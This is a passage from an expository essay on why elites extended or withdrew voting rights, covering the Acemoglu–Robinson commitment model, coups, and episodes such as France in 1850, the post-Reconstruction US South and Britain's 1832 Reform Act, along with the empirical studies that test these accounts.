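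If a coup would destroy less than 32, the poor have to offer the rich something to prevent it. Suppose that coups are feasible only in recessions, which come in one period out of ten. The most the poor can offer is to drop the tax to zero in every recession. The rich know that they will still pay it in nine out of ten later periods, and avoiding those payments is worth 0.9 × 3.2 × 9 = 25.9 to them. When a coup would destroy between 25.9 and 32, tax cuts in recessions prevent it, and Acemoglu and Robinson call the democracy semi-consolidated. When it would destroy less than 25.9, no tax cut is enough and the rich take power.

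Here the poor face the same commitment problem the elite did. Both sides would be better off with a moderate tax and no coup, but the poor cannot commit to keeping the tax moderate once the threat of a coup has passed. Here too, a more frequent threat makes the problem easier to solve. If recessions came in four periods out of ten, the rich would enjoy low taxes more often, and tax cuts would prevent any coup that cost more than 17.3.

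In the full model, the elite may have to concede the vote again at the next recession, so a country can alternate indefinitely between democracy and elite rule. Acemoglu and Robinson's example is Argentina, where universal male suffrage took effect in 1912. Coups ended democracy there in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and it was restored in 1946, 1973 and 1983. Britain had no such reversal. They attribute the difference to inequality, which leads voters to choose higher taxes and so gives the rich more to gain from a coup. Inequality also makes temporary transfers less likely to satisfy the poor, so the poor tend to be most likely to lose the vote in the societies where they can most easily force the elite to grant it.

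One remedy is to redistribute land or education once, so that voters want less redistribution later. Venezuela distributed about 19 per cent of its farmland after democracy returned in 1958, and its democracy lasted. But the rich can see a land reform coming, which gives them a reason to support a coup before it takes effect. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the coups in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. After the coup in Chile, 43 per cent of the land that Salvador Allende's government had expropriated was returned to its previous owners or otherwise removed from the reform.

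Voters might instead adopt a constitution that limits taxes, but this works only if later voters find the constitution hard to amend. The constitution is therefore another promise whose durability needs explaining.

The vote is also harder to withdraw when people expect democracy to last. Some investments pay off mainly under democracy, and Acemoglu and Robinson include among them the effort people put into parties and unions. If people expect democracy to survive, they invest more, so a coup would destroy more, and democracy does survive. If they expect it to fall, they invest less, which makes it easier to overthrow. Two countries with the same wealth, inequality and constitution could therefore differ in how safe the vote is, simply because people in one of them believe it is safe.

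### Keeping the vote but losing its effect

An elite may not need a coup if it can win most political contests despite the new voters. In Acemoglu and Robinson's 2008 model, both sides can spend money and effort on de facto power, for instance by bribing politicians, capturing parties or hiring paramilitaries. Whichever side ends up stronger chooses the economic institutions for that period and the political regime for the next.

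The elite has an advantage in this contest because it is small. Suppose there are ten landowners and 1,000 labourers, and each labourer produces one sack of grain. In a free labour market the labourers keep all of it. Under a repressive system, a tenth of the crop is lost and the two sides split the rest equally, so each labourer has 0.45 sacks and each landowner 45. A landowner who stands to gain 45 sacks will readily pay for a campaign, while a labourer who stands to lose 0.55 will probably leave the campaigning to others.

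Let θ be the elite's total spending, φ the power that each unit of it buys, and η the extra power that citizens have in a democracy. The strength of popular protest, ω, varies unpredictably from year to year. If the citizens spend nothing, the elite wins whenever φθ − η is at least ω. The elite spends until another unit would raise its chance of winning by too little to be worth the cost. When φ and the value of winning are the same in both regimes, it stops at the same value of φθ − η. The elite therefore spends η/φ more in a democracy and wins just as often. With η at 20 and φ at 2, ten extra units of spending cancel the whole effect of the vote.

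Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance. Citizens get the same economic institutions with the vote as without it, but society wastes more on the struggle when they have it. When political institutions are harder to change than economic ones, the model can also produce a captured democracy, in which elections continue indefinitely while economic policy favours the elite. Institutions that favour the elite may then be even more likely than when the elite rules openly.

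The cancellation is exact only if money buys as much power in a democracy as it did before. A secret ballot, for example, lowers φ by preventing a landlord from checking how his tenants voted. Strengthening the citizens' side has a less predictable effect. A moderate increase in η gives the elite more reason to fight democracy, so citizens may lose more often, while a large enough increase can make democracy permanent. Cross-country studies disagree about whether democracies choose different economic policies from dictatorships, as one would expect if elites offset the vote only in some places.

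### France in 1850

In 1850 an elected French assembly passed a law that removed about 2.8 million men from the electoral rolls, out of some 9.6 million. The revolution of February 1848 had given the vote to all adult men, raising the electorate from about 250,000 to more than nine million. Conservatives won a large majority in the assembly in 1849, but the left won by-elections in Paris in the spring of 1850. The law, passed on 31 May, required voters to have lived in the same place for three years, which they normally had to prove from the tax rolls. Workers who moved to find jobs could not meet the requirement.

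The new voters had parties, newspapers and clubs, though the government had been closing many of them. About half a million people signed petitions against the law. But the army had crushed a workers' rising in June 1848, and the leaders of the left told their supporters to stay calm and wait for the next elections. The majority in the assembly judged correctly that it could exclude these men without a revolt. The 2000 model relies on the vote being hard to withdraw, but it was easy to withdraw here because the workers' de facto power had collapsed within two years of their winning it.

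The poor also did not act as a single player. Even after the purge, most of the remaining voters were peasants and others of modest means. If all poor people had wanted the same policies, excluding some of them would have achieved nothing, since the rest would have voted the same way. The conservatives excluded urban workers because many of them voted differently from people in the countryside.

President Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte asked the assembly to repeal the law in November 1851, and it narrowly refused. When he seized power in December, he announced the return of universal male suffrage, which gave his coup a popular cause. The excluded men regained the vote after nineteen months, but without the power it had briefly carried, because they now voted for a weak legislature in elections that officials managed on the government's behalf.

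### The US South after Reconstruction

Black men in the former Confederate states gained the vote during Reconstruction, the period of federal intervention after the Civil War, and in 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying it because of race. Black people were then a majority of the population in South Carolina, Mississippi and Louisiana. Black voters were also a large share of the electorate, and a party depended on their support, so they seemed to meet the conditions for a vote that lasts.

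White Southerners first used violence and fraud to reduce the effect of these votes. After 1877 the federal government stopped using troops to protect Republican governments in the South. Beginning with Mississippi in 1890, Southern states rewrote their constitutions to include poll taxes, literacy tests and other devices that did not mention race. In Louisiana the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900. For generations, this disenfranchisement affected Black schools and wages as well as elections. According to Salt Lake Community College's *Expanding Voting Eligibility in American History*, Black turnout in the former Confederacy was still about 50 percentage points below white turnout in the 1950s.

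Acemoglu and Robinson use the South as their main illustration of invariance. After slavery ended, planters kept large plantations and cheap labour through intimidation, lynching and laws that made it hard for workers to leave. But the case goes beyond invariance, because Black Southerners also lost the vote, one of the legal rights they had gained with federal military support. The white elite first used de facto power, including local force, to offset the Black vote. Once it controlled the state governments, it used them to pass new laws that removed the vote.

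In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), the US Supreme Court declined to order Alabama to register Black voters. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if most white people in the state intended to keep Black people from voting, adding a name to the register would not stop them.

Racial restrictions on voting elsewhere suggest that an outside enforcer matters a great deal. *Racial Restrictions on Voting* (Dharmapala, 2024) records which of 131 mainly English-speaking jurisdictions had such restrictions between 1730 and 2000. Extensions and reversals of voting rights came in waves, and relatively few places were free of restrictions throughout. When colonies became independent and local settlers gained control, the probability of a racial restriction rose by about 60 percentage points within ten years, compared with an average probability of 33 per cent across the data. The estimated rise is smaller,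 but still clear, among only the places that changed status.

Colonies did not become independent at random, but restrictions were not already increasing in the ten years before independence, which makes it more plausible that the change of control caused the rise. Imperial governments depended less on local settlers and so had different incentives, though Dharmapala doesn't conclude that they were more egalitarian. The federal government played a similar part in the South during Reconstruction and again in the 1960s. Between those periods, it withdrew, and Black voters had to defend their rights against people with more weapons and wealth, which they mostly could not do.

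### Voters who choose the next voters

People who have just gained the vote risk losing it again, and those who granted it risk that the new voters will admit others. Jack and Lagunoff study electorates that choose their successors in this way. They rank citizens, for example from richest to poorest, and give the vote to those at the top. In each period the median voter, who has equal numbers of voters on either side, decides both the current policy and who may vote in the next period. If the 21 richest people can vote, the eleventh richest decides. By admitting the next 20, the eleventh in effect hands the next period's decisions to the twenty-first, who is a little poorer.

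Giving up control can be worthwhile for whoever currently sets policy, because other people's private decisions affect them. Other people decide whether to work, save, pay for a public good or join a revolt based on the policies they expect. A ruler who promises better policies while keeping control faces the same problem as the ruler who wanted a channel dug. A successor whose interests are closer to the peasants' will carry those policies out. Jack and Lagunoff prove that the median voter extends the franchise if and only if the resulting change in private behaviour benefits that voter on balance. Larger benefits justify larger extensions.

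The result fits Britain's slow, irregular reforms better than a single grant of universal suffrage does. Each electorate could admit the next group down the social scale, and the new median voter could then decide whether to go further.

Someone who foresees this may refuse even the first step. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analyse such refusals in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). They could arise in a society with an elite of 10 people, a middle class of 20 and 70 poor people, where those who have the vote decide by majority who will have it next year. The yearly payoffs to a member of each group are as follows.

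| Who can vote | Elite | Middle class | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite only | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Elite and middle class | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Everyone | 2 | 6 | 6 |

All three groups prefer a shared government of elite and middle class to rule by the elite alone. But once admitted, the middle class would have 20 of the 30 votes and would gain by admitting the poor, so the elite would get 7 for one year and 2 every year after. With δ at 0.9, admitting the middle class is worth 7 + 9 × 2 = 25 to the elite, while keeping it out is worth 50. The elite would accept the change only if it were so impatient that δ was below 0.4.

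The middle class would promise to stop there, since it would have 5 a year instead of 2, but the promise would not be credible while the middle class held a majority. If the elite kept a veto over further admissions, it would let the middle class in, so the middle class would be better off with less power.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin show that, when people are patient enough and their preferences don't form a cycle, an arrangement is stable unless people with enough power under the current rules to replace it prefer another stable arrangement. Universal suffrage is stable in the example because the poor have a majority and like it best. Shared government is unstable because the middle class would move on to universal suffrage. Rule by the elite is therefore stable, because the only stable alternative is universal suffrage, which the elite likes less.

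### When voters can expel a group

The same reasoning applies to removing voters. Suppose three groups with 3, 4 and 5 members divide 12 sacks of grain a year equally among everyone who has the vote, and a majority of votes can expel a group. Any two groups can expel the third and share its grain. But if the groups of 4 and 5 expelled the smallest, the group of 5 would have a majority of the nine remaining votes and could expel its partner. The group of 4 would then get 5.3 sacks for one year and nothing afterwards, instead of 4 every year. The smaller partner in any pair faces the same danger, so if all three groups are reasonably patient, they stay together even if they dislike one another.

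Equal groups are less safe. With 4 members each, two groups can expel the third, and neither then has the majority needed to expel the other. Each of the two then gets 6 sacks a year instead of 4 and can expect to keep getting them.

A stricter rule can also make expulsion easier. Suppose the groups have their original sizes of 3, 4 and 5, and expelling one takes two thirds of the votes. The groups of 4 and 5 have nine of the twelve votes, so they can still expel the smallest. Afterwards, the group of 5 would need six of the remaining nine votes to expel its partner, and it has only five. Because the rule protects the partners from each other, they no longer have a reason to protect the third group. Giving every group a veto would prevent this, as would setting a threshold too high for any two groups to reach.

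An admitted group is therefore in danger when the others have enough votes or force to remove it and trust that none of them will be removed next. White politicians in the American South had to reassure poor white voters of this, because poll taxes and literacy tests threatened them too. Louisiana's constitution of 1898 exempted a man from its literacy and property tests if he, his father or his grandfather had been entitled to vote on 1 January 1867, before Black men in the state could vote.

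## Whether fear of revolt extended the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the nineteenth century combines three claims. Unrest tends to come before reform. Elites reform because unrest makes them fear a revolution. They offer the vote, not just money, because nobody would believe a promise to keep paying.

A case can support one of these claims without supporting the next. Suppose a government extends the vote a year after a wave of riots. It may have already planned the reform, and people may have rioted because they expected the plan to fail. Or the riots may have frightened ministers into acting, but only to win over the rioters' richer allies. The case fits the commitment argument only if the government gave the vote to people who might otherwise have revolted, so that they could count on future benefits. Most of the statistical studies test whether unrest preceded reform or whether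 fear caused it, and few test the commitment argument.

### Unrest before reform

Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) compiled the rules on who could vote in countries across the world since representative institutions began. According to Treisman's *Democracy by mistake* (2020), the main result was that, across 348 extensions of the vote, reform was more frequent after political unrest. Przeworski concludes that revolutionary threats explain the extensions to poorer classes, while votes for women had more to do with winning elections.

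The unrest in this test consists of riots, strikes and demonstrations, which were poorly recorded before the First World War. The test therefore mostly misses the period the theory was meant to explain. Przeworski also compared unrest with reform without adjusting for other influences, to keep as many countries as possible in the sample.

Treisman found that historians mention popular mobilization before 75 to 84 per cent of democratizations between 1800 and 2015, depending on how democratization is defined. These figures cover only countries that democratized, so they don't show whether unrest was rarer in countries that did not. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman, whose work Treisman summarizes, found conflict over distribution in only about half of 78 transitions between 1980 and 2008. In the other half, people may have protested over something other than the division between rich and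 poor.

Another problem with using a country's own unrest to explain its reforms is that the same political and economic conditions may produce both, as Aidt and Jensen (2011) point out in an early version of *Workers of the World, Unite!*. A split in the government, for example, could encourage protesters and also lead one faction to propose reform. Unrest and reform would then occur together even if no minister feared the protesters.

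### Revolutions in other countries

The later version of *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) gets around this problem by using revolutions abroad. News of a revolution in Paris could make the Danish government more worried about revolt in Copenhagen and encourage would-be rebels there, but Danish politics had not caused the revolution. In March 1848 the king of Denmark watched revolution spread across central Europe and hurriedly promised reform, including a wider franchise, to a crowd outside the palace.

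Aidt and Jensen counted an event as revolutionary when, for a month or more, at least two armed groups with substantial popular support each controlled important parts of the state. They found 42 such events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and based their main estimates on the 16 largest. They asked whether these events were followed by a rise in the share of men who could vote in 12 Western European countries, and whether they helped explain when 21 European countries passed reforms.

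One additional revolution was associated with a two-percentage-point rise in the share of men with the vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75 per cent higher odds of a reform. If a country had a 4 per cent chance of reforming in a given year, those higher odds would raise the chance to nearly 7 per cent. The estimates account for income, education, urbanization, war and other influences. According to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, the link was stronger for countries geographically or linguistically close to the revolution.

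But a revolution can also spread ideas. Danish liberals might have admired what the French were doing, and the Danish king might have come to agree with them. Aidt and Jensen adjust for changes that affected all of Europe in the same two-year period, but ideas, like fear, probably spread more easily between neighbours and between speakers of related languages. They calculate that to explain away the whole result, the influences they could not measure would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as those they could. That makes a spurious correlation unlikely, but it doesn't show that fear connected the revolutions to the reforms.

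Historical case studies give weaker support. In research that Treisman describes, David Art looked for evidence that fear of revolution prompted 16 Western democratizations in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Art found significant evidence in two and ambiguous evidence in three more. These results are compatible with a revolution abroad nearly doubling a small chance of reform, since most reforms could still happen for other reasons. Ministers may also have been reluctant to write down that they were afraid.

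Aidt and Jensen study whether threats lead to reform and don't test the commitment argument. Their version of the model leaves out the elite's option of paying people off without giving them the vote. They acknowledge that this option is vital to explaining why the vote works as a commitment, but they don't need it for their own question.

### The Reform Act of 1832

Britain's Reform Act of 1832 allows a closer look at who feared revolt and what they did about it. Before the Act, many seats belonged to decayed medieval boroughs where a local landowner in effect chose the member of Parliament, while large industrial towns had no seats. In November 1830 the Whigs, who favoured limited reform, formed a government under Earl Grey after a long period of Tory rule.

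The bill came close to failing several times. On 22 March 1831 the House of Commons approved it by 302 votes to 301. The government then lost a vote on a detail, and Grey called an election, which was in effect a referendum on reform and gave the Whigs a solid majority. The House of Lords rejected a second version in October, which set off riots. When the Lords obstructed a third version in May 1832, Grey resigned and unrest broke out in the industrial towns. The king then agreed to appoint enough new lords to pass the bill. The Lords gave way, and the bill became law in June.

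In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) studied whether the rural unrest known as the Swing riots affected the 1831 election. The riots began in Kent in August 1830, and most took place between the elections of summer 1830 and spring 1831. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many had occurred within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. Both elections used the old voting rules, so the researchers could compare each constituency's two results and test whether constituencies with more riots nearby moved further towards the Whigs and their Radical allies.

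Fear of revolt did extend the vote. In the simplest estimates in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, each nearby riot was associated with a rise of 0.37 to 0.57 percentage points in the reformers' share of a constituency's seats, so ten riots would be associated with a rise of about 4 to 6 points. On these estimates, the riots explain about half of the reformers' average gain between the 1830 election and the next. The riots did not predict the 1830 result, which came before most of them, and this suggests that they had not simply happened in places that already leaned towards reform.

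Aidt and Franck also tried to rule out a local cause common to both the riots and the Whig votes. The first riots broke out in the Kent village of Sevenoaks, and the unrest seemed to spread along the roads. Towns a short journey from Sevenoaks would therefore have had more riots for reasons unrelated to their own politics. Aidt and Franck used travel time from Sevenoaks to isolate this part of the rioting. With this and other methods, they estimated effects two to five times as large as their simple estimates. Effects of that size would account for the entire swing to the reformers.

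Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, rejects this conclusion. The estimates based on travel time assume that one more riot has the same effect everywhere. But the first riot near a town might alarm its voters much more than the fortieth, and riots might alarm voters in one town but not another. The travel-time method and the simple comparison then give different weights to different places, so the gap between their results is little guide to the true effect. Saiegh finds that this explains why the travel-time estimates are so much larger. Saiegh argues that when the estimates are interpreted properly, the historical evidence doesn't support the claim that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill, or that fear of revolution drove voters to the Whigs.

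Later work on the riots raises another doubt about the method. Leon-Ablan, Aidt and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, found that news of the riots travelled through personal and trade networks but not through transport networks. Travel time from Sevenoaks might still predict where riots occurred. But if the unrest spread through trading ties, political opinions may have too, and towns near Sevenoaks could have shifted towards reform without fearing revolt.

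This leaves the simpler finding that reformers gained more ground where there had been more riots. Fear is one explanation. Voters may also have blamed the Tories, who had governed for more than twenty years, for the conditions that led labourers to riot. The election results can't separate these two explanations.

### The vote that passed by one

Members of Parliament could themselves respond to the unrest when they voted on 22 March 1831. They had won their seats before most of the riots, so the riots could have affected how they voted but not who was in the Commons that night. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) compares members of the same party whose constituencies had experienced different amounts of violence, peaceful agitation and petitioning.

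Rural riots had no effect on how members voted. Violence in towns had some, but petitions and public meetings about reform mattered more. Members were also more likely to support the bill if they came from counties that would gain seats under it. Aidt and Franck calculate that urban violence, agitation and self-interest were each strong enough to have changed the outcome. But two more votes against would have defeated the bill, so almost any influence can count as decisive.

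The same two economists found that the Swing riots influenced voters in the spring of 1831 but not the members who had voted a few weeks earlier. If the first finding withstands Saiegh's criticism, distance may explain the difference. Voters in a market town could see burning hayricks from their windows. Most members did not live in the constituencies they represented, and most kept a house in London.

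Another limitation of both studies is that they can detect fear only if it varied from place to place. If the riots frightened every landowner equally, members from quiet counties would have been as eager for reform as members from violent ones, and comparing them would show no effect of fear. Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt (2015), whose work Aidt and Franck summarize, used the bond market to measure the mood of the whole country. The interest rate investors demanded on British government debt rose in the months before the Act and fell immediately afterwards. Investors evidently saw a danger that the Act removed, though that danger may have been political deadlock as much as revolution.

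Peaceful pressure is also hard to distinguish from threat. Politicians who see a meeting of several thousand people learn how many current or future voters care about reform, and also how many people can assemble at short notice. A petition could likewise have influenced a member of Parliament as a sign of public support or as a threat. The finding that petitions mattered more than riots counts against the view that violence won the reform, but less clearly against the view that fear of revolt did.

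### What Earl Grey meant by "revolution"

The meaning of a much-quoted remark by Grey is disputed. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, the prime minister introduced the bill in 1831 by explaining that its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Aidt and Jensen use the same words as evidence that Grey had violent upheaval in mind. Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, a note last revised in 2024, argues that Grey meant something else.

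Osborne first corrects the quotation, which joins two statements from different occasions. Grey spoke about revolution on 22 November 1830, in his first speech as prime minister, more than three months before the government had a bill. The statement opposing annual parliaments, universal suffrage and the secret ballot comes from a newspaper article published a year later. Lord John Russell, not Grey, introduced all three versions of the bill.

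Osborne takes the "revolution" Grey hoped to prevent to mean a wholesale change in the electoral system, including universal suffrage. Just before the famous sentence, Grey had promised a reform that would satisfy the public without endangering the country's institutions, and had said that anyone who rejected such a reform expected "revolution and not reform". Revolution here is something people might demand from Parliament, which fits Osborne's reading better than it fits an armed uprising.

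The speech as a whole is more consistent with fear of revolt as a motive. Grey also warned of "violent disturbance" and said that restoring public confidence in Parliament was essential to the country's safety. The Swing riots were under way at the time. A prime minister could easily have worried about both dangers, since people who lost hope of getting a vote from Parliament might try to overthrow it. But Osborne's argument means that this sentence can no longer be read as Grey admitting that he gave people the vote because they might rebel.

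In Osborne's reading, Grey still hoped that a small concession would prevent a larger loss. But the larger loss would have been universal suffrage, so Grey wanted to give some people the vote to keep it from most of the others.

### The labourers who rioted and the householders who gained the vote

The Swing rioters did not get the vote in 1832. They were landless farm labourers on short contracts, and much of their anger was directed at landowners and tenant farmers. The Act gave the vote to borough householders whose property was worth at least £10 a year, and to groups in the counties that included tenants paying £50 a year in rent. According to Aidt and Franck, the Whigs never sought the labourers' political support. The Whigs put down the riots by force, with the Tories' tacit approval.

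This fits the model poorly, because in the model the elite gives the vote to the same people who threaten it. The next Parliament was not generous to the labourers either. In 1834 it passed a law that made it harder for poor people to get relief outside a workhouse.

Defenders of the theory can reply with a later version of the model, which Treisman summarizes. In this version, giving the vote to the middle class can be enough to prevent a revolt if the poor need middle-class leaders to carry one out. Aidt and Jensen apply this reasoning to 1832, arguing that the likely leaders of a revolution were middle-class radicals and liberals, and that a small extension of the franchise could win them over without offering much to anyone else.

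A writer in the *Poor Man's Guardian*, a newspaper that campaigned for a wider reform, described the same strategy in a November 1831 article that Osborne reproduces. In it, a rich man owes a pound to each of twenty men, who have no legal way to make him pay. They pester him together until he offers five pounds. He pays five of them in full, rather than a quarter to each of the twenty, and asks the five to keep the others away. He chooses the strongest, cleverest and most influential, who need the money least. The five stand for the middle class and the other fifteen for the workers. Supporters of the bill were telling workers that it was a first instalment of their rights, and the writer answered that it gave them nothing.

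The story is consistent with fear having led to reform, but it makes the commitment argument much narrower. The debtor makes a credible settlement with the five and none with the fifteen, who are now less able to enforce their claim because their best allies have left. In the model's terms, giving the vote to one part of a threatening coalition can lower the chance that the rest will ever be able to revolt. A group that needs allies to pose a threat may therefore help win a reform that leaves it worse off.

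The theory fits better if the threat that mattered came from the towns. Middle-class organizations such as the Birmingham Political Union supported and perhaps helped organize the unrest of May 1832, and many of their members stood to gain the vote. But they were not the poor majority whose demand for redistribution is central to the 2000 model.

The Act may also have made a different promise credible. Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023) explain it as part of an effort to build a stronger state. The gentry had opposed professional police forces since the seventeenth century because they feared these would make the Crown too powerful. Once reform had made elections and budgets more accountable, taxpayers could trust their representatives to control the police. This is also a commitment argument, since it explains the reform by a need for assurance about how the government would use its power. But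 the assurance was for taxpayers, and part of the police's job was to control rioters.

### Testing the commitment argument itself

Evidence that fear caused reform cannot show that the elite was solving a commitment problem. As Dower and colleagues explain, unrest makes a government more likely to extend the vote, but also more likely to hand out money or send in troops, and almost any theory in which rulers respond to pressure predicts this. Testing the commitment argument requires comparing groups that are all capable of causing trouble, to see whether those that can do so only occasionally receive more representation than those that can do so more often.

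Their study of the Russian Empire made this comparison and linked frequent peasant unrest to fewer peasant seats in the district assemblies. Those seats mattered. Earlier research by co-author Steven Nafziger had shown that assemblies with more peasant members spent more on public services and taxed the nobility more heavily. The tsar's government was also plainly worried about revolt. In 1856, after Russia's defeat in the Crimean War, Alexander II said it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to happen from below. When abolition came in 1861, former serfs received much less land than they had hoped for, and unrest rose sharply while officials were drafting the law on the assemblies.

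In Russia, the government feared revolt, and the pattern of seats matched the model's prediction. But the evidence on rural schools in districts without assemblies went against the commitment argument, and Dower and colleagues conclude that no existing model accounts for both results.

The comparison with districts that had no assembly is imperfect, however, because those districts were in outlying regions, including western borderlands where Polish Catholic nobles held local power and peasants often rebelled. Officials might have neglected schools in the most troubled parts of these regions because they distrusted whoever would run them, or for other reasons that had little to do with placating peasants. The school results therefore weaken the commitment argument but do not refute it.

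Przeworski also doubts Acemoglu and Robinson's reading of Germany, citing the economic historian Peter Lindert's finding that Bismarck's insurance programmes redistributed very little. If German workers accepted these programmes in place of political power, they received little in return.

### Rulers who lost power by mistake

Treisman's study tests the commitment argument against the largest number of cases. Treisman started with 316 episodes that met at least one of eight definitions of democratization, and dropped 46 with no identifiable democratic reform. For each of the remaining 270, Treisman wrote a summary from historical sources and used a five-point scale, from "very probably no" to "very probably yes", to judge how well several theories fitted the episode.

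In an episode that fits the commitment argument, people with economic demands mobilize against the elite, and the elite responds by bringing the poor into politics. Redistribution then increases, the protesters go home, and the rich do not soon cancel the benefits or restore the old regime. On average across the eight definitions, about 5 per cent of democratizations probably or very probably met this description. Only South Africa in 1994 earned the highest rating. The weaker matches include Belgium in 1848, Sweden in 1917–19 and Britain's Third Reform Act of 1884, though Treisman thinks the governing party's hope of winning more seats also explains the British case.

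Treisman gives several reasons why unrest preceded so many democratizations but commitment explained so few. In up to half of the cases, depending on the definition, someone overthrew the old rulers, and their successors brought in democracy. Some protests had nothing to do with redistribution. In Armenia in 1997–98, the president lost office over policy towards the disputed territory of Nagorno-Karabakh. Some governments wanted democracy to help them redistribute less. In 1989, Poland's Communists hoped that bringing the opposition into politics would win its support for painful price reforms.

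According to Treisman, rulers' mistakes contributed to between 67 and 85 per cent of democratizations, depending on the definition, and to 74 per cent on average. The rulers of France, Chile and Argentina, for example, were not trying to give up power when they made such mistakes. King Louis-Philippe refused to extend the vote even slightly in 1848, although an adviser begged for fifty or a hundred thousand new voters, and a revolution drove him from the throne. Augusto Pinochet held a referendum on his rule because he was sure he would win it. Argentina's generals started the Falklands War and lost.

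These percentages depend heavily on how Treisman coded the cases. The commitment argument has to pass several tests, but an episode counts as a mistake if the ruler probably made any one of ten kinds of error that contributed to the outcome. The ten include making too many concessions and making too few, and using too much force and using too little. A historian who knows that a ruler fell can usually think of something the ruler should have done differently.

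Treisman tries to guard against hindsight by requiring that a better option was available at the time, and accepts that a ruler who loses a sensible gamble has not made a mistake. But telling a bad decision from bad luck requires some idea of the odds the ruler faced. In the corrected version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, for some frequencies of crisis the elite does best by sometimes offering the poor money instead of the vote, even though the poor occasionally revolt in response. A historian would probably describe an elite that refused reform and lost everything as short-sighted, but it might have been following this strategy.

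An early mistake can also lead to a deliberate bargain. Holding the referendum he lost was a mistake from Pinochet's own point of view, but he then spent years negotiating protections for the army. Treisman labels such a case democratization by mistake even when a theory of deliberate choice explains what followed, and this overlap occurs in 19 per cent of cases on average. A commitment problem might therefore still explain the terms of the bargain, even when a mistake forced the ruler to negotiate.

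Because the study includes no rulers who made mistakes and survived, it can't show that mistakes make democracy more likely. Treisman acknowledges this and makes no general causal claim. The coding also rests largely on one person's judgement. A research assistant recoded 14 episodes from the same sources and agreed about all 12 that Treisman had attributed to mistakes. This suggests the coding is consistent, but the check covered only 5 per cent of the cases. The overall result is more reliable than any single judgement, since about two thirds of the rulers who made one mistake made at least two.

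The definitions also matter, because Treisman counts large or threshold-crossing moves towards democracy, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson set out to explain nineteenth-century extensions of the vote, many of which were small. Theories of deliberate choice do somewhat better before 1927 than afterwards, but even in the earlier period none of the five Treisman tested accounts for more than a fifth of cases.

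The low figure for commitment is harder to dismiss than the high figure for mistakes. Even if half of the supposed mistakes were reasonable gambles, that would not show that elites extended the vote to guarantee future redistribution. Treisman found that rulers chose democracy deliberately in 23 per cent of cases on average, but only about a third of these cases fit any of the five theories. In the rest, leaders had other reasons, including foreign occupation and international pressure.

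## Votes and benefits given without a threat

In the Acemoglu–Robinson model, a group that can never revolt gets neither transfers nor votes. Yet in the nineteenth century a British Parliament elected by men gave married women rights over their children, property and earnings, and in 1918 it gave many women the vote, though nobody expected women to overthrow the government. Such concessions are impossible in the model because its elite acts as one player, cares only about its own income and gains nothing from the poor except peace. Other explanations each drop one of these assumptions. Several may be right, each about different cases, since no theory of deliberate choice that Treisman tested fitted more than a fifth of democratizations.

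### Trading favours for sewers

People who can already vote may want the vote extended to others because politicians would then treat existing voters better. *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) illustrates this with a simple example in which 120 people own a sack of grain each and 60 of them can vote. The government can take all the grain and either build a sewer worth 3 sacks to every person or give the grain to people it chooses. If one party promises the sewer, the other can win by promising slightly more than 3 sacks each to 39 of the 60 voters, leaving the other 21 voters with nothing.

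If all 120 people can vote, 39 favoured voters are no longer a majority, so both parties promise the sewer. The 21 neglected voters gain 3 sacks each and the other 39 lose almost nothing. Since none of the 60 existing voters knows beforehand who will receive the favours, they all have a reason to extend the vote. The other 60 people, who used to lose their grain and get nothing back, get a sewer without having to threaten anyone.

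In the full model, voters also have party loyalties, and politicians direct favours to the people who switch sides most easily. Loyal voters, who may be a majority of the electorate, get little. Whether they support reform depends on how useful public works are. If no public works are worth building, new voters only claim a share of a fixed sum, and the whole elite opposes giving them the vote. If public works are valuable enough, a majority of the elite wants to extend the vote, though the voters who receive the most favours never do.

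British cities in the 1830s badly needed public works. Life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 years, more than ten years below the national figure, and cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831–32. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, filtered water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief fell from 2 per cent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century. These figures fit a demand for public works better than a demand for transfers. But what governments did after reform doesn't show why Parliament passed it, and Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear of revolt may also have played a part.

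On this theory, voters extend the vote to people without power when both groups need something that politicians can't give to one person at a time. Cholera spread from London's poor eastern districts to the rich western ones, so a sewer in the east protected both. Hunger doesn't spread, so voters have no such reason to extend the vote to a group that mainly needs food.

### Recruiting voters against a rival

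If politicians had favoured swing voters before reform, those voters should have benefited most from the old system. Llavador and Oxoby (2004), in *Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise*, point out that this is hard to reconcile with the usual view that the landed aristocracy benefited most. In their model, landlords and capitalists each have a party. Capitalists want taxes to pay for things that help industry, such as railways and schools, and landlords oppose such taxes. Each side seeks allies among the workers.

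Suppose the voters are 40 landlords and 60 capitalists. The median voter is then a rich capitalist, who would pay more tax than others and wants only a little of this spending. The capitalist party can give the vote to 40 industrial workers, who want a lot of it. These workers offset the landlords, so the typical capitalist becomes the median voter. A forty-first worker would begin to push spending above what the party wants, so the party stops at 40. The landlords' party, by contrast, either keeps all workers out or gives all of them the vote, because the farm workers who might side with it are the poorest and would be the last to qualify under any income test.

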